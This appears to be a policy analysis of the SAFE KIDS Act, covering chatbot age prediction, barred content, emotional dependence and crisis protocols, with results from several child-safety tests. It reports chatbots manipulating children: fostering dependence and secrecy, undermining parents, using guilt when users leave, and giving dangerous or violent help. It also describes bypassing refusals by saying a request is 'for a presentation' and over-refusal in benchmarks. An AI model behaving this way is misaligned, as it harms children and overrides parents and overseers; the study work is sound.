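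### The age prediction that ChatGPT already uses

NIST tests software that estimates age from faces, but ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, relies mainly on behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system for ChatGPT's consumer plans that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, other patterns of use and the age of the account. It can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

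OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a restricted version of ChatGPT that reduces graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play, among other things. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system classes them as under 18. An adult placed there by mistake can keep using the restricted version or prove their age through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, and Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days.

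The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would class about 12 million of them as adults. The 12% figure emerged in a dispute over OpenAI's plan to let adults generate erotic content, a plan the company then postponed indefinitely. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

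ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and resented having to give up privacy to get out. These complaints show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the system detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

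The bill would treat all logged-out users as children. It would also change how OpenAI handles conflicting signals. If OpenAI's behavioural model flags an account as a child's and a selfie then produces an adult estimate, section 3 would require the company to use the younger result. OpenAI could reply that the model and the selfie are two stages of one technology with one final result. A passport would avoid this dispute, because a documented date of birth should amount to actual knowledge. OpenAI would also have to keep reviewing every account, whereas it currently stops predicting users' ages once they have verified them.

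Less is publicly known about other companies. Figueira and colleagues note that Character.AI has also announced an age-estimation system to find users under 18 but has not disclosed how it works. In their experiments, all five chatbots failed to act on a child's stated age. Those experiments did not test ChatGPT's present system, because they concerned children under 13 and overlapped with the start of OpenAI's rollout.

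### Ten million users

When a chatbot has many more adult users than children, software with a modest error rate can flag almost as many adults as children. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million child users and 9 million adult users, and its software mistakes 5% of the children for adults and 10% of the adults for children. It would miss 50,000 children and flag the other 950,000, but it would also flag and restrict 900,000 adults. Adults would hold 49% of the 1.85 million flagged accounts.

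Hanaoka and colleagues measured error rates that can be used in the same calculation. They combine the errors for ages 13 to 17 into one figure, giving less weight to the younger ages, and the errors for ages 18 to 71 into another, weighting each year of age equally. The table applies those figures to the same 10 million users at two thresholds.

| Software and threshold | Children missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
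|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (5% and 10%) | 50,000 | 900,000 | 49% |
| Regula, 22 | 21,000 | 621,000 | 39% |
| Regula, 25 | 3,000 | 1,134,000 | 53% |
| Yoti's newest entry, 22 | 48,000 | 477,000 | 33% |
| Yoti's newest entry, 25 | 16,000 | 828,000 | 46% |
| Viante, 22 | 370,000 | 54,000 | 8% |

The invented rates were roughly right, though good software at the lower threshold misses somewhat fewer children and restricts somewhat fewer adults. Raising Regula's threshold from 22 to 25 identifies 18,000 more children but restricts another 513,000 adults, or about 28 adults for each additional child. Viante's software restricts almost no adults but misses more than a third of the children.

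Most of the restricted adults are young. Ages 18 to 24 cover about 13% of the range from 18 to 71, and Regula's software restricts 12.6% of adults at the higher threshold. If a third of a service's adults were under 25, as might be true of an app popular with students, the share restricted could roughly double. The check would rarely cause trouble for most people over 30.

Section 3's preference for the younger signal would catch more children but restrict even more adults. If a provider used two systems, each with the illustration's error rates, and their mistakes were unrelated, a child would get through only if both systems failed. That would happen in 0.25% of cases, or 2,500 children. An adult would have to pass both systems, and 19% would not. The 1.71 million adults restricted as a result would make up 63% of all flagged accounts. In reality, both systems would often misjudge the same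 people, so the true effect would be smaller.

At OpenAI's reported 12%, the hypothetical service would miss 120,000 children. The rest of the row can't be calculated without a matching rate for adults. A regulator would need both error rates, because a provider can improve either one by letting the other rise. The bill would also give companies mixed incentives. Restricting an adult doesn't violate it, which favours a high threshold, but annoyed adults may move their subscriptions to another service.

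### Privacy and anonymity

Adults whom the software flags as children can accept the child version or give up more information, and critics of age checks worry about the second option. In writing about the GUARD Act, EFF warns that hackers have repeatedly broken into outside services that hold identity documents and face scans for age checks. It adds that requiring companies to recheck ages periodically forces them to either keep the sensitive data or collect it again. The SAFE KIDS Act also requires periodic rechecks.

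Supporters can answer that the bill limits how long providers keep the data, and that estimation doesn't require stored documents. Hanaoka and colleagues confirm that facial estimation can work without keeping a photograph. This answer is good for selfies that a company deletes immediately, but weaker for identity documents. Even if documents are kept for only seven days, as at Persona, there are always some to steal, and the bill limits retention to what is "reasonably necessary" without setting a number of days.

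Losing anonymity can harm users even if no data leaks. EFF argues that once a company has verified who someone is, it could link every conversation to that identity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and some would stop asking if their names were attached. OpenAI partly conceded the point when it first announced its plans, calling the checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Its present arrangement reduces the privacy loss, because Persona sees the document and OpenAI doesn't. But OpenAI still receives the date of birth or age estimate, and the user has to trust both companies.

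The effect on adults therefore depends on what "verified" means. If an age estimate is enough, only flagged adults who want the full service would have to consider showing a document. If the bill requires proof of age, EFF's objection applies to every adult user.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that rules of this kind can harm young people's privacy because companies must collect more data, and more sensitive data, to comply. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* makes the related point that a legal duty gives companies a reason to analyse faces they might otherwise have left alone. Behavioural estimation could use chat records the provider already holds, but studying everyone's conversations for signs of age is still profiling, and the bill's vague term "age estimation data" may do little to limit it.

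For supporters, the possible harm to children outweighs all this. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* quotes Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, telling Congress that "proper age verification" to keep under-18s off chatbots would save many lives. At the same hearing, as Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* reports, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that AI companions shouldn't be available at all to children below a certain age. Both were arguing for exclusion, which the SAFE KIDS Act doesn't require. Its milder approach lowers the stakes of an error for adults, who keep a working chatbot when the software gets their age wrong, and so makes imperfect estimation easier to defend. (Whether the Constitution permits compulsory age checks is disputed, and Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that it does.)

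### ITIF's alternative: flag the child

In the August 2026 paper for ITIF, Ambrose lists age checks for all users first among policies to avoid. Ambrose argues that self-declared ages are easy to falsify, and that document checks make people reveal their identities and shut out adults without government identification. Ambrose also doubts that legislators can sensibly limit checks to sexual or violent conversations, since people disagree about whether discussing sexual orientation or a war belongs in those categories. Ambrose further objects that general rules take decisions away from parents, who know how mature their own children are.

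Some of this applies only loosely to section 3. The bill requires age checks whatever the topic, so it doesn't have to classify conversations at this stage, but the checks cover everyone. It also relies on estimation, which Ambrose accepts is more private than checking documents. Ambrose cites a success rate of 99.3% for Yoti's software with users aged 13 to 17. In NIST's results under Challenge 25, Yoti's newest entry wrongly passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17, close to the 0.7% failure rate implied by Ambrose's figure, but 5.6% of girls.

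Ambrose would have Congress require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag" instead of requiring age checks for everyone. A parent could switch it on when setting up a device, or later in the settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that material if it was on. The parent would set the age once per device, chatbot companies would not have to collect any new data, and adults would not notice any change.

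The supporters' best reply is that the flag protects only the children whose parents set it. In the example of 10 million users, parents would have to flag 95% of the children to match software that misses 50,000 of them. Some parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot, and others will never open the settings. The Raines and Garcia had already objected to proposals that put most of the burden on families. But the flag restricts almost no adults, while the software restricts 900,000. Which is better depends on how many parents would use the flag, and there is no good figure for that.

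Dropping the requirement to estimate ages might not end age checks. EFF makes this argument about the CHATBOT Act, which explicitly does not require age verification. Its duties apply when a service has reason to believe that a user is a minor, so a company that fears liability has a strong motive to check users' ages. The SAFE KIDS Act's standard of what a provider "reasonably should have known" would create the same motive even without the estimation clause.

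The two approaches could also work together. A child flag from a phone is an age signal from an operating system, so a provider could use it under section 3 as drafted. The flag would override an adult estimate because the younger age applies when signals conflict. The main disagreement is over devices that send no flag. Ambrose would let chatbots treat users of those devices as adults, while Curtis and Schiff would have chatbots treat them as children until the provider had grounds to think otherwise.

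## Limiting harmful content and emotional dependence

Section 4 of the SAFE KIDS Act would limit what a chatbot may write to a user its provider has classed as a child. Some limits concern dangerous or sexual content, which most large companies already try to block. Others concern manipulation and emotional dependence, which are harder to police because each reply in a harmful friendship may look harmless on its own.

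### The barred content

Under the U.S. Senate text, a provider could not "knowingly or recklessly" offer a child a chatbot that generates content that:

1. promotes or meaningfully encourages eating disorders, disordered eating or extreme weight loss;
2. encourages unlawful activities or instructs someone in them;
3. does the same for activities that may be lawful for adults but risk a covered harm to a child;
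4. includes graphic violence or sexually explicit conduct;
5. depicts anyone engaging in obscene matter or child sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes;
6. encourages physical or severe emotional harm to others;
7. encourages or promotes suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm.

Most of these bans apply only to encouragement or instruction, so a chatbot could still explain what anorexia is or why some people harm themselves. The ban on unlawful activities has no threshold of seriousness, so it covers advice on copying a film illegally as well as on making a bomb. The ban on activities that are risky for children is broader still. Read literally, it could cover driving lessons for a 16-year-old, since driving is lawful for adults and physically dangerous.

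A separate clause on sexual exploitation, section 4(a)(6), would bar chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or instruct a child to do so, that help any user create sexualised images of children, or that involve a child in obscene material. Unlike the seven bans above, this clause isn't limited to child users. That makes sense for sexualised images of children, because an adult may ask for them. But the words "engages in sexually explicit conduct" would also seem to cover erotic chat with a verified adult, as in OpenAI's postponed adult mode. The clause's heading refers only to the exploitation of a child, so a court might well read it more narrowly.

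The bill takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from the federal criminal law on child sexual abuse images. It excludes educational and healthcare content, so sex education would remain available. The definition lists physical acts, so it might not cover a chatbot flirting with a 14-year-old or playing a devoted boyfriend. Only the bill's rules on dependence would apply to that behaviour.

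### "Knowingly or recklessly"

The bill defines neither word. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so carelessness isn't enough. The sponsors seem to have chosen this standard deliberately, because the bill's rule on deceptive interface design uses "knowingly or negligently" instead.

The standard is difficult to apply to a large language model, which picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see a safe answer, while a tester who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If children ask that question 100,000 times a month, they will get about 2,000 dangerous answers, and the provider can calculate that in advance.

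On the strictest reading, a provider that knows its chatbot sometimes fails is knowingly offering "an AI chatbot that generates" barred content. Every provider would then be breaking the law, because no current model is free of such failures. Under a more workable reading, liability would depend on whether the provider ignored a serious risk it could have reduced. The relevant facts would be the failure rate, the severity of the harm, the available fixes and how quickly the provider adopted them, though the bill does not set an acceptable failure rate.

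A rule that depends on what a company knows can also tempt companies not to look for problems. The SAFE KIDS Act limits that temptation by requiring yearly risk assessments and audits that test the chatbot's outputs, so a provider that complied could hardly claim not to know its failure rates.

### Chatbots tested with invented children

Researchers have estimated such rates by posing as children. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, invented three 13-year-olds. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) says each had 20 prepared prompts for ChatGPT on a different subject: self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or substance abuse. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports a total of 1,200 prompts, which implies that CCDH sent each one about 20 times. The group labelled more than half of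 the replies dangerous, including some that gave advice on hiding an eating disorder. PBS reported that when ChatGPT refused to answer, the researchers could often get the answer by claiming it was "for a presentation" or a friend.

CCDH and CNN then tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of replies and discouraged violence in 12%. ASIS International reported that Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of replies, while Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI helped in 97% of replies. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, which the bill would plainly bar. Other replies are harder to classify.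 ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence, which is help but might not count as encouragement or instruction.

CCDH wrote its prompts to expose failures, so its figures don't show how often children receive such answers in everyday use. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, used more ordinary conversations. An AI program played children aged 10 to 17 on 11 popular apps with default settings, and another graded the results. The apps failed in 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Most handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech well, but did worse on manipulation and attachment. Seven of the 11 coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. The bill's third ban could cover that advice, since such a relationship is lawful for an adult but exposes a child to sexual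 exploitation.

Children also see AI answers in search engines, which the bill may not cover. Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 Google searches through accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), Google's AI search features failed all five of the group's tests for severe harm and gave instructions for making deepfakes that could be used for bullying.

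The most detailed and most recent test is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For this test, 12 clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering immediate danger, medical advice and relationships with the chatbot. An AI program played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers then copied each conversation at a key moment and continued the copies differently, so that the teenager accepted help in one and turned it down in another. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and graded them on 22 criteria.

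The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. They used it to tell the model that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The failure rate fell to 24.9%. It fell from 54% to 15% on emotional dependence, from 26% to 5% on romantic and sexual boundaries, and from 56% to 22% on help with substance misuse.

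Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these percentages are higher than the share of conversations with a failure. They also relied on an AI judge, whose ratings matched clinicians' only moderately on replies to which a criterion applied. The comparison between results with and without the prompt is more reliable than either percentage because both used the same scenarios and judge.

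### What companies changed

OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a restricted teenage version of ChatGPT since the 2025 tests. Its models have also improved, though not steadily. In Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, their KORA scores rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. The score of xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points over three consecutive releases. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also found GPT-5.4 weak. It failed 58% of 500 prompts, the worst of seven models, while GPT-5.5 did much better and Claude Fable 5 failed only 2.3%. Most of those prompts imitated users trying to exploit children, not children themselves. Among the 18 chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the added prompt, at 14.0%, and Google's Gemini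 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

These tests use different questions, so their results can't be read as a single trend. But they show that a newer model can be less safe for children than the one it replaces, which supports the bill's requirement for a new risk assessment before children can use a materially different version.

Some problems persist despite years of publicity. KORA found that Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline disconnected since 2023. Character.AI promised a lonely 10-year-old a secret friendship that would never end, much like the relationship in the Setzer case.

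The easiest improvement is to tell the model that it is talking to a child. Herlin reports that all 32 models did better when told the user's age, by 26 points on average, and the added prompt helped all 18 chatbots in Mock and colleagues' test. Under the bill's legal standard, a provider that didn't pass its section 3 age estimate to the model would have trouble denying that it was reckless, because published tests show that sharing the user's age with the model prevents many failures.

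### The notice and the nine behaviours

The first rule on dependence would require providers to tell each child clearly, in language suited to children, that they are dealing with an AI system, and to repeat this at least every 30 minutes during long sessions. The bill doesn't specify whether the 30-minute interval restarts if a child leaves briefly and returns. It also doesn't require the notice to suggest a break. California's chatbot law requires reminders for minors both that they are talking to an AI and that they should take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The SAFE KIDS Act lists "usage reminders" only among its general safeguards and sets no interval for them.

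The bill bars providers from knowingly or recklessly offering a child a chatbot whose output "would reasonably lead a child of the same age" to think the chatbot is human. The bill lists nine examples of such output, but few clearly fit that description.

| Listed behaviour | Would it suggest that the chatbot is human? |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient, conscious or human | Yes for "human", not necessarily for the others |
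| Output designed to promote isolation or primary emotional reliance on the chatbot | Not necessarily |
| Role-play that materially interferes with real relationships | Sometimes |
| Encouraging a child to keep things from a parent or trusted adult | No |
| Output designed to discourage breaks or suggest frequent return | No |
| Asking for gifts or spending to maintain the relationship | Possibly |
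| Advertising products during the conversation | No |
| Trying to diagnose or treat a health problem | Only if it poses as a clinician |
| Discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an adult | No |

A provider could therefore argue that these behaviours break the law only when they would also make a child believe the chatbot is human. It could then cite the half-hourly notice as a defence to most of the list, since a child who has just read "this is an AI" is less likely to be misled.

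One reply in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test shows what could still be allowed. They wrote a prompt as a child whose parents had discovered the child's AI friend and taken away the phone. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, replied that the parents couldn't uninstall the AI friend from every device, suggested using a library computer or school tablet, and told the child to memorise the web address. The reply undermines the parents and encourages dependence, but no child would conclude from it that the chatbot was human.

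A court would have good reasons to reject the narrow reading. That reading would leave the item on advertising with almost no effect, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. The clause's heading also mentions "inappropriate dependence" separately from misleading human impressions. Congress could still remove the doubt by banning the nine behaviours separately.

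Other wording would cause problems even after that repair. Two of the items cover only output "designed to" have a certain effect, but nobody at the company designs individual replies, so a regulator might have to show that the company trained or instructed the model to keep children talking. The phrase "a child of the same age" would also be hard to apply because Section 3 requires providers only to separate children from adults. A company may not know whether a user is a credulous six-year-old or a sceptical 17-year-old.

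The bill's list also omits flattery, though constant praise could count as promoting emotional reliance. Of the behaviours KORA measured, whether an app flattered the child best predicted its safety. The safest apps calmed a child's feelings instead of amplifying them.

### What research shows about dependence

Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after joining Character.AI. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) describes her family's claim that she became intensely dependent on a chatbot called "Hero", which used role-play and affirmation to isolate her from them. The bill's items on isolation and role-play closely match those allegations. Studies of larger groups examine whether a chatbot's design makes people attached to it and whether that attachment harms them.

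There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design affects how attached people become to it. In an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including people's reliance on the AI and willingness to share personal information. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking model, not the most extreme one, so a provider that removed only blatant declarations of love could leave in place the version that creates the most attachment. The researchers caution that growing attachment isn't necessarily harmful, because it deepens in healthy human relationships too.

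Direct evidence also supports the item on discouraging breaks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of them used tactics such as guilt, fear of missing out, or role-played physical restraint, and these tactics made people stay longer. Banning these tactics doesn't depend on proof of long-term harm, because they interfere with a user's decision to leave. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting conversations end naturally and never having the chatbot show jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

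It is much less clear whether companionship makes people worse off. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by lonely people seeking out the chatbot. But three weeks is short, and a trial of that size could easily miss a small average effect or a rare severe one.

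Longer studies give more reason for concern but are less able to separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Participants whose use was more intense at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) in intensity went with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with others. The resulting difference in well-being was about 0.02.

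Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. Heavier users were also less likely to answer the second survey. But people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, whatever their first reason for using the app, which supports the bill's broad coverage.

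*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. However, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which using companion chatbots was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. This finding is also an association, so the users may have differed from other people to begin with.

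The Zhang, four-country and Japanese studies included only adults, so they can't confirm whether teenagers are more vulnerable, though still learning how friendships work could make them so. The evidence therefore best supports the items on the bill's list that target manipulation, such as encouraging secrecy or making a child feel guilty for leaving. A general rule against companionship would have weaker support.

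### Whether reminders help

The half-hourly notice is based on the idea that children will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University challenged that idea in an opinion paper in February 2026. Laestadius told The Independent that "the evidence does not currently support this idea". Campos-Castillo added that people often confide in chatbots because chatbots aren't human and so won't judge them or spread gossip at school. The notice would remind such users of a quality they already know about and like.

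The two researchers also argue that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. For a teenager with nobody else to talk to, a message that their confidant isn't real could be painful. The researchers' paper draws on existing research and doesn't report a new experiment. They want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026).

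Older evidence also suggests that knowing a chatbot is a machine isn't enough to protect users. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966, turned users' statements into questions, and people attributed feelings to it although they knew it was a machine. Tech Policy Press cites this "ELIZA effect" to argue that disclosure alone doesn't address emotional risks. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment, but that repeated reminders suited to the conversation might help if combined with limits on what the chatbot does.

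The SAFE KIDS Act combines the two, though its reminders are timed. If a child is describing abuse when the half hour ends, the provider can't delay the notice, but it could have shown it earlier. The provider also controls the wording, and Herlin's results suggest that the notice could usefully direct children to a trusted adult. How often a model directed children to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation in KORA's safety scores, while avoiding humanlike behaviour accounted for about 1%. The 77% partly reflects how KORA defines safety, because the scores cover many risks besides dependence and good answers to several of those risks involve an adult. Still, a notice that also asked "is there someone you could tell about this?" would probably do more good than one that only said the chatbot is software.

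A clear notice can correct a young child's mistaken belief that a person is typing. That justifies a notice at the start, and perhaps some repetition for young children, but the evidence doesn't show that a 16-year-old needs one every 30 minutes.

### Character.AI's alternative

After several lawsuits, Character.AI went further than a notice and moved in October 2025 to limit long conversations between its chatbots and users under 18, Futurism reports. This is closer to the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from companion chatbots, than to the SAFE KIDS Act, which would let them use chatbots with restrictions. Limiting long conversations is also simpler, because the company doesn't have to decide which chatbot friendships interfere with a child's real life.

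The policy works only if the company recognises its young users, and it still allows shorter conversations. In KORA's test, which took place after the restriction and used short conversations, the chatbot still told an imaginary 10-year-old, "I’d choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret’s safe with me." Futurism also found that users could still talk to characters based on real mass murderers. Limiting conversation length gives dependence less time to develop, but a provider would still need content rules for the conversations it allows.

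When one company restricts its companion chatbot, teenagers can still move to another app or a general assistant. The SAFE KIDS Act would apply the same rules to nearly all the alternatives, which is one of the better arguments for a law instead of voluntary limits.

### Three conversations tested against the text

If a 14-year-old asks a chatbot what the atomic bomb did to people in Hiroshima, an honest answer would describe burns and radiation sickness. Most of the bans don't apply, because the answer doesn't encourage or instruct anyone to do anything. But the fourth ban covers content that "includes" graphic violence, and the bill doesn't define graphic violence. The exception for educational material applies only to sexually explicit conduct. A factual account like one in a school textbook would probably be allowed, but a survivor's detailed testimony might not be, and a cautious company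 could block both.

Badly designed tests would encourage that caution. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) argues that some child-safety tests flag too many prompts as problematic and that the field relies too heavily on refusal as a measure of safety. On Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test, for example, a program that answered every prompt with the same one-line refusal passed 99.9% of the time. The test deliberately includes only requests that a chatbot should decline or redirect, so it can't detect whether a chatbot also refuses to teach history. An auditor would need to add ordinary schoolwork to detect that. Congress could also help by extending the educational exception to cover violence.

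A 12-year-old asks a chatbot to play Luna, a girl who lives in a lighthouse. When asked, the chatbot says in character that it is human. This is literally a "claim" to be human, although the child invented the game and knows it is fiction. A court that required a real risk of confusion would allow it, but a stricter court might not. The safest course is for the chatbot to play Luna but truthfully answer sincere questions about what it is.

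Then the child writes that she would rather talk to Luna than go to a friend's birthday party. The game can continue if Luna replies that she would love to hear about the party afterwards, but begging the child to stay promotes isolation and discourages a break. The provider will find it much harder to judge whether the friendship as a whole "materially interferes with real-world relationships", because it sees only the conversation. Hours of use late at night, or repeated mentions of cancelled plans, would be reasonable warning signs. A company unwilling to look for them might switch off role-play for children, which would also end many harmless games.

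Common Sense Media reported in 2026 that 37% of tweens and teenagers had used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems. A 16-year-old might tell a chatbot that her heart races before class and she can't sleep, and ask whether she has an anxiety disorder. Under the bill, the chatbot could explain what anxiety is and that a doctor or school counsellor can help, but it couldn't tell her that she has a disorder unless it was a regulated medical device. Whether it could suggest slow breathing is less clear. A school leaflet might contain the same advice, but a strict regulator could call it an attempt to "treat" her symptoms.

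Current chatbots would often break this rule. In Mock and colleagues' test, chatbots wrongly gave mental-health diagnoses in 60% of the relevant cases, even with the prompt for teenagers. Failures rose by 9.9 percentage points when the teenager pressed for an answer after the chatbot had set a limit. Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake. In Common Sense Media's 2025 tests, described in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, they handled clear questions well in short exchanges but did far worse in long ones, failing on conditions that included anxiety.

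Suppose the 16-year-old then says she doesn't want to tell anyone. The bill would bar the chatbot from encouraging her to keep it from her parents or discouraging her from seeing a doctor. But the chatbot could drop the subject, because the bill doesn't require it to keep suggesting help in an ordinary conversation about anxiety. Mock and colleagues found this pattern in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. When a model noticed a risk but skipped or delayed a step that the clinicians' criteria required, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

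## Responding to a crisis and notifying parents

Section 4(a)(4) of the SAFE KIDS Act would require a provider to write a crisis-response protocol before opening its chatbot to children, and then to follow it. Under the U.S. Senate text, the protocol applies to any conversation indicating that "a user" is at risk of a covered harm, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or harm to others. That wording includes adults, but the duties to support the user, refer them to outside help and notify a parent apply only when the user is a child.

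The protocol must also keep the chatbot from prompting users to get around it. For example, a chatbot that refused a dangerous question couldn't offer to answer it if it were for a story. OpenAI says Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings in roughly that way. The rule wouldn't apply if a user thought of the workaround without the chatbot suggesting it.

### Detecting a child at risk

A company can detect a crisis in two main ways. The model may detect the danger and change its reply, or separate software may score messages for signs of danger and send the worrying ones to staff. The bill doesn't specify a method or set a minimum detection rate.

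The protocol covers any conversation that "indicates" a risk, but the provider must refer a child to help only when it or its chatbot "determines" that the child has expressed suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm themselves or others. A provider whose software missed an obvious warning could argue that it had no duty to refer the child because it had made no such determination. The FTC could reply that the conversation still indicated a risk, so the provider had to follow its protocol.

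Crisis conversations are a tiny share of ChatGPT's total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If users under 18 showed explicit signs at the same rate as all users, The Decoder's figure of 100 million users under 18 would imply about 150,000 such children a week. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the estimates considerably.

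Chatbots recognise explicit statements much better than hints. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a report on tests by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, found that four leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. But they often missed symptoms that a teenager revealed gradually, or attributed them to physical or lifestyle problems. Software that scores each message separately could make the same mistake.

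### Support and referral

Once a provider determines that a child is in danger, it would have to give "timely in-service support" and a clear referral to an outside crisis service, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The bill doesn't define in-service support, and providing it could conflict with the bill's ban on attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health. Asking "are you safe right now?" is a normal part of helping someone in a crisis, but a company might worry that the question would count as starting a diagnosis, and so show only a phone number. The FTC could prevent this by confirming that basic safety questions count as support.

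Current chatbots nearly always refer users who clearly disclose suicidal thoughts or intent to help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations from September 2026. In each, the user began by disclosing passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts or suicidal intent. Every conversation included a referral to a crisis line or another human source of help, and 99.7% included one in the first reply.

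The rest of the reply is often weaker. Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates AI training data, tested 25 models for *DistressBench* (2026). Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and set the criteria for a good reply to each. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Replies written by clinicians met 98.7%, which is expected because clinicians also set the criteria. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step for connecting the user with help.

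The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT's replies before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, and its funders include makers of some of the products it tests, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Three child and adolescent psychiatrists identified 201 mental health prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

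| Replies that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

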